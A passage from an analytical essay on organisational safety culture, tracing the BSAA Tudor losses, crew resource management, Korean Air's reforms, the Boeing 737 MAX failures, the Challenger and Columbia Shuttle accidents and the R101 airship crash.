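After *Star Tiger* vanished, the government grounded the Tudor. Bennett attacked the decision in the press, and the board dismissed him in February 1948. The official explanation in Hansard (1948), the record of parliamentary debates, was that his public statements contradicted the board's views and were the last of a series of differences. Ministers at first presented the dismissal as a matter of confidence between a board and its executive. But according to *Comment Upon Bennett Dismissal*, a press report, the junior minister disclosed that a BSAA Tudor had reached Bermuda after 14½ hours with too little fuel for a normal circuit of the airfield, and said that such incidents had some bearing on the board's loss of confidence. When an MP asked about rumours that Bennett had told pilots not to enter defects in the Tudor's log,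 the minister would neither confirm nor deny them.

The public inquiry under Lord Macmillan criticised a lack of care in the flight planning but found nothing serious enough to explain the loss of *Star Tiger*. On 19 January 1949, two days after *Star Ariel* was lost, the government told Parliament that all the inquiry's recommendations had been in force since before its report came out (Hansard, 1949). The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), BSAA's larger state-owned competitor, absorbed it at the end of that year.

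It is unclear how much of this record was due to culture. The aircraft were certainly poor. BOAC had refused an earlier version of the Tudor because it performed so badly in tests, according to TIME's *Last of the Tudor IVs* (1949). The routes were long and crossed oceans and high mountains, and forecasters knew little about the jet stream. Bennett had left by the time *Star Ariel* disappeared, but Jay Rayner, who wrote a book about the *Star Dust* crash, argues that the culture Bennett had created outlasted him.

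Flight Safety Australia counters the argument about routes with the example of Qantas, which made 271 non-stop wartime flights of about 32 hours between Perth and Sri Lanka without losing an aircraft. By the calculation used earlier for test programmes, however, that record rules out only loss rates worse than about 1 in 90.

The Bathurst and Dakar crashes are better evidence that culture mattered. Neither involved a Tudor, and an airline can choose not to send out a pilot with five hours on the type at night in an overloaded aircraft. Bennett's later career also counts against him. In 1950 a Tudor belonging to his charter company crashed in Wales, killing 80 people. Its centre of gravity was outside the permitted limits, and the company had added eight seats without waiting for approval of new loading instructions.

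It is impossible to say how much of the blame for the two disappearances belongs to the aircraft's design and how much to the way it was maintained. Peter Duffey, who flew Tudors for BSAA after Bennett left, suspected the petrol-burning cabin heater. A pressure switch in the heater often failed, so ground engineers routinely bypassed it to keep the heater running, and a pipe carrying flammable hydraulic fluid ran close by. If Duffey was right, the aircraft were lost through a combination of bad design and a tolerated shortcut.

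### Training captains to listen

Standard procedures did not ensure that captains listened to their crews. Amalberti writes that after the technical improvements of the 1960s, most of the remaining risk seemed to come from crews. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. His colleagues had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point. American investigators recommended that airlines train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness.

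In June 1979 NASA, which also does aviation research, held a workshop for airlines in San Francisco called *Resource Management on the Flightdeck*. Its researchers had interviewed pilots and studied accidents, and they argued that crews seldom crashed because they lacked flying skill. Poor leadership, communication and division of work were more often the cause. United began the first comprehensive crew resource management (CRM) programme in 1981. It borrowed heavily from courses for business managers, and some pilots resented this. Later programmes dealt more with specific tasks, such as briefing and catching errors, and had crews practise them together in simulators.

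The psychologist Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas wanted to measure whether attitudes changed. His *Cockpit management attitudes* (1984) introduced a questionnaire on which pilots rated their agreement with statements about command, communication and the effects of stress. In a 1986 study, Helmreich and colleagues compared the answers of pilots whom an airline's examiners had rated above or below average, and found that attitudes distinguished the two groups well. This linked the questionnaire to a measure other than the pilots' own answers, although examiners who liked a consultative style may simply have given better marks to pilots who shared it. When airlines gave the questionnaire before and after CRM courses, most pilots moved towards the attitudes taught, but a minority moved the other way, and the gains tended to fade.

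The largest comparison is *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (2000), by Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, which drew on more than 30,000 airline crew members and 1,033 hospital staff. Ninety-seven per cent of pilots, but only 55 per cent of consultant surgeons, rejected steep hierarchies in which seniors are not open to juniors' input. Twenty-six per cent of pilots denied that fatigue affected their performance, against 70 per cent of the surgeons. These results fit the idea that aviation had given up some personal authority. But airlines had spent almost two decades teaching pilots the approved answers, and nobody had asked a comparable sample the same questions in the 1960s. A pilot who endorses open discussion on a form may also still ignore a first officer in flight.

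Airlines also needed to hear about mistakes that had not ended in a crash. The idea has military roots. According to *How did aviation become so safe, and beyond?* (Stoop, 2017), a 1940s survey of American military aircrews, possibly the first study of near misses in aviation, found that human performance mattered more than the aircraft. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

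The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so from 1976 NASA collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA agreed not to penalise people for most unintentional violations if they reported them within ten days. The scheme has since received well over a million reports, which are more useful for identifying hazards than for measuring how often they occur.

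### The dispute over Korean Air

Korean Air's aircraft losses in the 1990s made it the best-known test of whether an airline can change its cockpit culture. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* (2008), which made the case famous, puts the airline's loss rate for 1988 to 1998 at 4.79 aircraft per million departures, against 0.27 for United. In August 1997 a Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. In December 1999 a cargo 747 crashed just after leaving London Stansted because the captain followed a faulty attitude indicator, and all four people aboard died. The flight engineer had called out the bank angle several times, but the first officer, whose own instrument was working, said nothing. Delta and Air France had suspended their partnerships with the airline earlier that year.

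In 2000 Korean Air put David Greenberg, a former Delta executive, in charge of flight operations. The airline brought in outside instructors, demanded better English, and gave less weight to seniority and military background when promoting pilots. It had no fatal accident in the next quarter-century. At the old loss rate, an airline making 100,000 flights a year would have less than a 1 per cent chance of going ten years without losing an aircraft, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

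Gladwell's explanation was national culture, in particular a deference to rank that kept junior crew from speaking plainly. Ashleigh Merritt, who worked with Helmreich, did find that pilots' attitudes vary by country. Her *Culture in the Cockpit* (2000) surveyed 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries and largely reproduced the national differences that the researcher Geert Hofstede had found among office staff. But the survey did not measure accidents. Critics have also objected that Gladwell's account of the Guam crash leaves out much of what the crew said to one another.

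Others blame military training. Many of the airline's captains came from the air force, and their old ranks could still matter in the cockpit. A third explanation is management. The American investigators of the Guam crash blamed the captain's handling of the approach and his colleagues' failure to monitor it. They listed the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors. They also criticised the FAA for disabling much of a ground-based system on the island that could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low.

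The timing supports management as the explanation for the airline's recovery, because its training and promotion rules changed between 1999 and 2001 while Korean society did not and military pilots remained at the airline. But the reforms may have worked partly by counteracting deference, and the British report on the Stansted crash recommended adapting imported training to Korean culture. In 2001 the FAA also downgraded South Korea's aviation regulator for several months, which gave the government its own reason to tighten supervision. One airline's recovery isn't enough to tell how much each of these influences mattered.

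### The 737 MAX

Boeing had built airliners for decades when two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had taken the idea from the KC-46, a military tanker based on its 767, but the tanker's version had more safeguards. It compared two sensors and stopped when the pilot moved the controls, whereas the 737 MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

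A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new in the cockpit. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would react within about four seconds. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

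The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The survey predates the crashes, so hindsight did not shape the answers. No matching survey exists from the 1970s or 1980s, and the common story that Boeing's culture decayed after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas rests mainly on the recollections of former staff. The evidence that the culture was poor by 2016 is therefore much stronger than the evidence of when it became poor.

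In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, without killing anyone. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reports that fuselage sections had arrived damaged from a supplier. Workers had to remove critical bolts to make repairs, and Boeing and the supplier lost track of the need to put them back. The National Academies began the study worried about newcomers to aviation. They concluded that lapses in safety management could make even the most established companies vulnerable, and that the FAA could not directly oversee every part of design and production.

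In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had required after the MAX crashes reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. The panel had examined more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. It also found that employees doing certification work could still face retaliation through decisions about pay and layoffs. In June 2025, federal accident investigators attributed the blowout to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA's supervision. After the blowout, the FAA had limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The increase reflects the regulator's greater confidence in the production line, but it does not show whether employees now feel freer to object.

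### What the accident rates can show

Despite these failures, flying became far safer. Amalberti uses Boeing's statistics for commercial jets to give rates of about 7 accidents per million departures in 1972, about 1 in 2017 and fewer than 1 in 2020. The latest industry figure, IATA's 1.32 accidents per million flights for 2025, comes from a different count, so it is not evidence that the trend has reversed.

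American figures go back further. The table uses the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Year | Fatal accidents | Aircraft miles flown (millions) | Million miles per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 17 | 1,130 | 66 |
| 1965 | 9 | 1,536 | 171 |
| 1970 | 8 | 2,685 | 336 |
| 1975 | 3 | 2,478 | 826 |
| 1980 | 1 | 2,924 | 2,924 |
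| 1985 | 7 | 3,631 | 519 |
| 1990 | 6 | 4,948 | 825 |
| 2000 | 3 | 7,524 | 2,508 |
| 2010 | 1 | 7,538 | 7,538 |

Miles flown per fatal accident vary a lot from year to year because the accidents are so few, but the figure rose about twelvefold between 1960 and 1975. No airline had a crew resource management (CRM) programme during that period, so CRM cannot have caused the improvement, though it may have helped to extend it.

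The choice of unit also affects how safe flying appears. Stoop shows that the death rate per passenger-kilometre equals the rate of fatal accidents per flying hour, multiplied by the average deaths per fatal accident, and divided by both the average number of passengers per aircraft and the speed. If aircraft fly twice as fast and nothing else changes, the death rate per kilometre halves, although an hour in the air is as dangerous as before. Part of the apparent gain in safety from the change to jets comes from their higher speed. Amalberti's series is the better guide to how the work itself changed because it uses rates per departure, which avoid this problem.

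Woolard argues that institutions came first, because the creation of the FAA in 1958 and of a separate accident investigator in 1967 made optional improvements mandatory. But American airlines also began flying jets in 1958, so the effects of the new regulator and the new engines are hard to separate. The deregulation of fares and routes by Congress in 1978 gives some evidence on commercial pressure, since critics expected airlines to skimp on safety as a result. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, counts an average of 3.2 fatal accidents a year in the 24 years after deregulation, against 6.2 in the 24 years before. It concedes that safety had already been improving at much the same pace. If competition did make airlines less cautious, the effect was too small to show in the national record.

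Technology, regulation and culture also depend on one another. CRM became much more useful once simulators could reproduce a whole flight, confidential reporting needed a promise of immunity from the regulator, and a ground-proximity alarm can't prevent a crash if the captain ignores it. Stoop treats institutions, investigation, engineering and knowledge as each necessary but none as sufficient. If that is right, the question of what percentage of the improvement came from culture has no definite answer, because the value of a change in culture depends on the equipment and rules around it. Statistical studies of how airlines learn get closer to an answer by comparing airlines that fly similar aircraft under similar rules.

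## The Space Shuttle, declared operational after four flights

NASA, the American space agency, moved the Space Shuttle from testing into regular service after four flights, whereas airlines reached their present level of safety over decades and hundreds of millions of flights. The first Shuttle, *Columbia*, reached orbit in April 1981. When it landed in California from its fourth mission on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that the Shuttles would be "fully operational" from the next flight. NASA did not need an outside regulator's approval for this, though an airliner needs the FAA's. In January 1986 *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the Shuttle's twenty-fifth flight, killing all seven people aboard. *Columbia* broke up while returning from orbit in February 2003, killing another seven.

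NASA left an unusually full record of how its idea of acceptable risk changed. Investigators of both accidents had access to its internal papers, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan worked through the archives of the first inquiry.

### Why NASA wanted the Shuttle to be operational

NASA promised routine flight before it had settled on a design. After the Moon landings, White House budget officials doubted that human spaceflight was worth the money, so NASA argued that one reusable vehicle would be the cheapest way to launch every American satellite. In theory, that required 50 flights a year. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces many of the Shuttle's later problems to this bargain and the tight budget that came with it. NASA chose solid-fuel boosters, which no piloted spacecraft had used before, largely because they cost less to develop. It accepted a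 design without a crew escape system because it believed the Shuttle would be far safer than any earlier spacecraft.

NASA also tested the complete Shuttle less thoroughly than its predecessors. Engineers tested the main parts separately on the ground and relied on calculation to certify the assembled vehicle. They never sent it into orbit without a crew before the first crewed flight. The four flights before Reagan's announcement were therefore the only orbital tests of the complete vehicle. *Columbia* returned from the first with 16 heat-protection tiles missing and 148 damaged.

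The board gives two reasons for declaring the Shuttle operational so early. NASA wanted the president to approve a space station, its next large project, and he was unlikely to do so while the Shuttle still counted as developmental. Europe's new Ariane rocket had also begun to compete for commercial satellite launches. Neither reason concerned what engineers had learned from the four flights. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's spaceflight office after the *Challenger* accident, said he did not think the word "operational" had "fooled anybody within the program". He called it a signal to the public that NASA should not have sent.

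NASA now had customers for the Shuttle. It charged them $42 million a launch, less than a third of the real cost, and in a 1983 brochure it advertised the Shuttle as the most reliable launch system in the world. By the end of 1985 the Shuttle had launched 24 communications satellites, and NASA had orders for 44 more. The Shuttle also carried a senator, a congressman and citizens of several other countries, and *Challenger*'s last crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe.

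The table compares NASA's plans with its results.

| | Original plan | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 50 | 9 |
| Preparation between flights | 10 working days | 67 days on average |
| Cost per flight, in 1971 dollars | $7.7 million | $52.9 million |

NASA had by then lowered its target to 24 flights a year by 1989, but that was still far more than it could manage. Staff compressed the crews' training and took parts from one Shuttle to launch another. The agency had taken on an airline's obligations, with paying customers, a timetable and passengers who were not professional astronauts, but its vehicle still needed almost ten weeks of work after every flight.

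### How engineers came to accept damaged seals

Morton Thiokol in Utah built the Shuttle's two boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The second ring was a back-up to the first, and putty shielded both from the burning fuel. Thiokol had adapted the design from the Air Force's very reliable Titan rocket, in which tightly fitting insulation was supposed to keep most of the pressure off the ring. Thiokol's rings had to withstand the pressure themselves, although nobody expected hot gas to touch them.

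In her 1996 book on the launch decision, Vaughan describes a five-step cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeated for years. Engineers noticed a sign of possible danger, somebody officially acknowledged that the risk had risen, engineers reviewed the evidence, they officially accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew. If it came back safely, the flight became evidence for the next review. Repeating this cycle often enough produced the normalization of deviance.

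The first warning came in 1977, more than three years before the Shuttle flew, when Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would squeeze the metal parts of a joint together on the sealing rings, but the parts bent away from each other and loosened the seal. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, records that Thiokol doubted the gap would cause significant problems and scheduled no more tests to investigate it. At Marshall, engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the first of which warned that a badly sealed joint could leak hot gas and cause a catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either memo.

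In 1980 a NASA committee assessing whether the Shuttle was fit to fly asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. The programme's staff answered that the tests already done or planned were enough, since Thiokol was fitting larger rings and thicker shims. That November NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning its failure could destroy the Shuttle but it had a back-up. According to the listing, nobody knew whether the back-up would work once pressure in the motor passed 40 per cent of its maximum. NASA had thus gone through the first four steps of Vaughan's cycle, and the Shuttle's first flight in April 1981 completed the cycle.

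After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. No recovered booster ever showed worse damage to a primary ring in one of these joints. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and tested new ways of applying it. Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the second ring, and in December they removed the "R" from the classification. NASA therefore adopted a stricter official view of the joint five months after Reagan had declared the Shuttle operational. This made little practical difference because, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts, NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint.

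*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), an article for forest firefighters, explains why the damage did not alarm engineers more. At first it was intermittent, and engineers would find a cause, sometimes just a piece of lint on a ring, correct it and then see several flights without trouble. In January 1985 a Shuttle flew after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, and hot gas got past a primary ring and reached the second. Engineers suspected the cold, but they had no proof and thought Florida was unlikely to have such weather again. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol recalled "no scramble to get temperature data".

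By the middle of 1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. Engineers had introduced a procedure that pushed the rings into the right position but also made erosion more likely. Since they had predicted the erosion, they took its regular appearance as a sign that they understood the joint. They also still believed that the second ring would seal if the first failed. That belief is compatible with the 1982 reclassification if they expected the second ring to seal in the instant before rising pressure opened the joint. In the month before *Challenger*'s last launch, NASA closed the erosion item in its problem-reporting system.

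On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a forecast far colder than at any previous launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for at least 53°F. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone for two and a half hours. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Boisjoly said the cold was "away from goodness" in their data, but he could not quantify the danger. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. Nobody spoke when a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and the shuttle launched the next morning at 36°F.

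Before an ordinary launch, those who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe. According to the Rogers Commission, contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready, and successive reviews led up to a conference under the head of spaceflight about two weeks before launch. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, the engineers instead had to prove that flying was unsafe. They lacked the data because nobody had treated the earlier cold launch as urgent.

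### Mistake or gamble

The commission called the decision to launch flawed. It concluded that managers at Marshall had kept the problem from their superiors, who would probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission saw *Challenger*'s loss as a predictable accident because managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Many people took this to mean that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

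To Vaughan, too, the disaster had looked like a typical case of misconduct, she told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26). In the National Archives, she read a commissioner's questioning of a NASA manager and realised that the commissioners had not understood the agency's technical language. Phrases such as "acceptable erosion" sounded reckless to outsiders but were everyday terms in NASA's reviews. She concluded that people had made the mistake of launching while following the rules, and that other organisations could do the same.

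Her best evidence is the engineers' behaviour. Those who opposed the launch had signed the earlier recommendations to fly with damaged rings. Some of their colleagues favoured launching that night, but the commission heard only from opponents. All but two of the engineers agreed that the case against launching was badly argued and unlikely to convince managers.

Vaughan adds that managers who thought the morning launch unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. That was still below Thiokol's 53°F limit, so waiting would not have met the engineers' objection. It would have made a deliberate gamble less dangerous with little delay, but managers did not see the launch as a gamble they needed to make safer.

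Vaughan's claim that managers followed every rule for launch decisions is harder to accept. The commission found that nobody reported the damage from the second flight at the top-level review before the third, and that Marshall did not enter it in its tracking system as it did other faults. Ray's memos are also evidence that people could see the danger at the time. In *System Effects*, Vaughan answers with what she calls structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew that the rings were eroding, she writes, but senior officials depended on the project engineers' own analysis to judge how serious it was. People shortened that analysis at each level, and the doubts tended to drop out. This explains why the reviews failed in general, but not why Marshall left that fault out of its tracking system in 1982.

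Whether managers gambled or made a mistake affects what an organisation should do after an accident. If they gambled, NASA could fix the problem by replacing them. It transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early, but a similar accident happened 17 years later under different people. That supports Vaughan's view that the decision was a mistake, although "mistake" is a generous word when managers demanded proof which their own programme had never paid anyone to collect.

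### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high estimates came from working engineers and the low ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

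The engineers' estimates were much closer. The Shuttle flew 135 times before it was retired in 2011, and two flights ended in disaster, or about one in 68. In the programme's last years, NASA safety analysts used what they had learned since the early flights to estimate that the risk of disaster had fallen from about 1 in 10 on those flights to about 1 in 90 by the end. If they were right, even the engineers had been far too optimistic, and luck played a large part in the 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last.

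Feynman did not conduct a survey, so his figures show that the two groups disagreed widely but not how many people held each view. Even so, the gap looks like a difference between two risk cultures. A test programme might accept a chance of loss near 1 in 100. At 24 flights a year, that would mean losing a Shuttle roughly every four years, and NASA could hardly have told the public so while inviting legislators and a teacher aboard. The managers' figure suited the service NASA had advertised. If they sincerely believed it, they were not gambling, which fits Vaughan's account. Engineers who thought the risk was a thousand times higher also kept approving flights, perhaps because they had never stopped thinking of the Shuttle as an experiment.

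### From Challenger to Columbia

NASA did not fly the Shuttle again for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, stopped launching commercial satellites, brought astronauts into management and said publicly that it would always treat the Shuttle as experimental. At first its staff did so. In December 1988, on the second flight after the break, debris from a booster hit *Atlantis* during launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the Shuttle's robot arm, and NASA later changed the material that had come loose.

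Outsiders continued to warn that another loss was likely. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in 1989 that estimates of the Shuttle's reliability ranged from 97 to 99 per cent. It calculated that at 98 per cent, NASA had an even chance of losing another Shuttle within 34 flights. NASA lost none in the next 80 or so.

During those years the Shuttle's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power, partly to pay for the space station. In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The committee, whose advice the Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes at length, wanted NASA to freeze the design, hand operations to a single company and cut back its own safety and quality checks. It thought NASA could do all this without making flights more dangerous, and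 complained that the programme was wasting money by remaining in a "quasi-development mode". NASA's standing safety panel replied in May that the word "mature" smacked of complacency and that engineers might never know the Shuttle well enough to freeze its design. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton that the cuts were the biggest threat to crews since *Challenger*.

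NASA followed Kraft's advice and in 1996 handed most Shuttle operations to a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Between 1993 and 2002 the Shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 to 17,462, and the number of NASA employees in it fell by more than half. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the programme at NASA headquarters, resigned after failing to stop the agency from moving control of the programme back to Houston, where it had been before the *Challenger* accident.

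After two close calls on one flight in July 1999, NASA asked an independent team to assess the Shuttle. The team reported in March 2000 that the Shuttle could not be called operational "in the usual sense", because it would always need extensive maintenance by highly skilled people. It warned of "success-engendered safety optimism" and of the temptation to accept a risk just because earlier flights had succeeded despite it. NASA stopped cutting staff that year. But in September 2001, a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had reduced the Shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

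Insulating foam had been coming off the Shuttle's external fuel tank since the first flight, although the design rules forbade it. The foam often damaged the tiles, but technicians replaced tiles after every flight anyway, so managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. They described new cases as "in-family", meaning within their previous experience. Large pieces broke away from one spot, near the struts that attached the Shuttle to the tank, on about one flight in ten. In October 2002 one of these pieces hit a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than similar earlier ones. They set a deadline for finding a remedy, then let it slip until after *Columbia*'s next flight. Another Shuttle flew before *Columbia* did, and before that flight NASA's safety office put the chance that foam would stay on at that spot at 99 per cent, even though nobody had fixed the cause.

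The schedule was tight again. NASA had told the White House and Congress that it would launch the last American section of a reduced space station by February 2004, and earlier technical problems had used up all the spare time. *Columbia*'s flight was unrelated to the station, but delaying it would have delayed the station flights.

About 82 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of foam struck its left wing. Engineers who saw the film the next day began work on the problem without waiting for orders and asked the Defense Department for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the request, apologised to the department because the engineers had not used the proper channels, and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the pictures without explaining how. Linda Ham, who chaired the management team for the flight, repeatedly said that foam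 was a maintenance matter. The engineers needed the pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, so managers had again put the burden of proof on the people with doubts.

The board gave NASA's organisation equal weight with the foam as a cause of the accident. Among the organisational causes it listed the "mischaracterization of the shuttle as operational rather than developmental", and it said the Shuttle had never reached the operational status that NASA and the nation gave it. This finding is not fully independent of Vaughan's earlier work, because she joined the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, as *NASA Cultures*, a collection that includes her work, notes. But the safety panel in 1985 and the independent team in 2000 had both told NASA that the Shuttle was not operational, without knowing that an accident would follow.

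### Whether the label caused the drift

The dates do not fit very well with the simplest reading of this history, that NASA grew careless after it called an experimental machine operational. Thiokol played down the opening of the joint in 1977, and NASA certified the boosters in 1980. NASA also began accepting foam damage before the declaration. Vaughan points out that designers had budgeted for replacing tiles from the start, so when foam damaged them on the first flight, NASA already had a category for the problem.

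The Shuttle's experimental status may even have encouraged the drift. Vaughan found that engineers expected faults on every flight because the Shuttle was new, so a new fault did not surprise them. In 1981, before the Shuttle was declared operational, NASA had set out a formal procedure for deciding before each flight whether the remaining risks were acceptable. An airline that found scorched engine seals would probably ground the aircraft because it would not expect such damage, whereas at NASA the damage was one of many faults.

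The programme's caution also slipped after 1986, when NASA had publicly stopped calling the Shuttle operational. NASA went on planning flights as though it could launch on or near any date it chose. If the label had been the main cause, dropping it should have helped for longer than it did. Openly treating a programme as experimental does not guarantee caution either. In 1967, while NASA was still developing the Apollo spacecraft, three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, and investigators blamed poor engineering.

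Still, the declaration probably made it harder to act on doubts. Vaughan writes that once NASA had declared the Shuttle operational, "developmental testing became impossible". As long as engineers had figures suggesting that the boosters were safe, they could not delay the schedule to find out why the rings were eroding. The Rogers Commission concluded that the drive to make the Shuttle operational had stretched the programme to its limit. It thought managers might have forgotten, partly because of past success, that they were still doing research and development. Before the *Columbia* accident, safe flights again encouraged the belief that the Shuttle was operational and made cuts in safety staff seem reasonable, much as Starbuck and Milliken's idea of fine-tuning would predict.

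The most convincing explanation is that NASA combined the habits of a test programme with those of an airline, though each set of habits is safer on its own. A test programme tolerates faults but stops to investigate them. An airline has to keep to its timetable, so it tries to operate only machines whose faults it already understands. NASA continued to tolerate faults while trying to keep to an airline's timetable. The promises it had made in 1972 led to both the "operational" label and the pressure to fly often. The label made that pressure harder to resist, but NASA would have faced much of it anyway.

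This explanation is hard to test with the Shuttle's own history. Only four flights preceded the declaration, far too few to compare the number of faults engineers accepted before and after it. It is also impossible to rerun the programme with the same budget and launch targets but without Reagan's speech.

### The limits of reasoning backwards from an accident

Investigators of both accidents started with the part that had failed and traced its history back, which makes almost every decision along the way look like a missed warning. The board recognised this problem and objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows that death may be imminent, and people at NASA did not see their decisions that way. Vaughan worked from documents written before the accident, which protects her account from distortions of memory but not from the bias of choosing to study the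 O-rings because they had failed.

NASA grounded the Shuttle over many other faults, sometimes for months. These included defective wiring, a cracked fuel duct and cracks in small metal balls in the fuel lines' supports. The same managers, under the same pressure, could therefore stop flights when they recognised a fault as a threat to the vehicle. The inquiries show that managers misjudged two faults but, like the disaster investigations Rasmussen relied on, do not show how often people accepted a fault and no harm followed.

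Successes are also hard to see in hindsight. Vaughan notes that after *Columbia* nobody could tell which accidents the reforms of the late 1980s had prevented. In *NASA Cultures*, Brown, a historian of technology, objects that the investigators used history and culture to explain managers' decisions but not the engineering. He points out that computer models had replaced much of the older hand calculation, and that engineers often could not see the models' limits. Before *Columbia*'s return, Boeing's analysts estimated the foam damage with a computer program whose limitations they did not know. It is easy to miss such a cause when concentrating on managers' attitudes.

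A fairer test would be to take every recurring fault that NASA had judged harmless and count how many of those judgements were sound. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA set up an engineering and safety centre to do roughly this, with a database going back to the Shuttle's first flights.

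## Craft offered to passengers while still experimental

Other organisations besides NASA have offered civilians places on craft whose faults engineers were still discovering. Official inquiries describe three cases: an airship lost in 1930, a rocket plane in 2014 and a submersible in 2023. The airship and the submersible were carrying passengers when they failed. The rocket plane was carrying only its two test pilots, but hundreds of customers had already booked.

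### R101 and the minister's timetable

In the 1920s the British government planned to link its empire by airship. It ordered one airship, R100, from a private company, and the Air Ministry built another, R101, at its own works in Cardington. R101 first flew in October 1929 and proved too heavy to carry a useful load to India. To gain lift, engineers loosened the wires around the gasbags so the bags could expand, but the bags then rubbed against the frame and leaked. In the summer of 1930 the engineers also cut the airship in two and added a section with an extra gasbag.

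That July, Frederick McWade, the ministry's inspector at Cardington, wrote to his superior that padding the frame would not fix the rubbing and that he could not recommend renewing the airship's permit to fly. His superior consulted the head of the airship programme, who defended the padding, and the warning went no higher.

The lengthened R101 made one trial flight, of about 17 hours in calm weather, at the start of October. An oil cooler failed, which prevented a full-speed test, and officials decided to do the test on the way to India. The ministry issued the certificate of airworthiness in the last days before departure, although its two outside experts had not finished their written report. Lord Thomson, the minister responsible for aviation, planned to fly to India and return to London by 20 October for a conference of the empire's leaders. In July he had insisted that officials keep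 to the programme because he had made his plans around it. Two days before departure he told them not to let his impatience sway their judgement, but by then they had arranged everything around his date.

R101 left on the evening of 4 October and crashed in wind and rain near Beauvais, in northern France, soon after two the next morning. Its hydrogen caught fire, and 48 of the 54 people aboard died, including Thomson and the leaders of the airship programme.

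A court led by the lawyer Sir John Simon investigated the loss of the R101. Its *Report of the R. 101 inquiry* (Simon, Moore-Brabazon and Inglis, 1931) concluded that a forward gasbag had suddenly lost gas just as a strong down-current struck. The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931) praised the court for reaching this conclusion by experiment and elimination, methods it needed because fire had destroyed much of the evidence and no officer had survived. In an extract published by The National Archives, the court reasoned that the captain probably had only minutes of warning, because the crew changed watch as usual at 2 a.m., which he would hardly have allowed if he had known of serious trouble.

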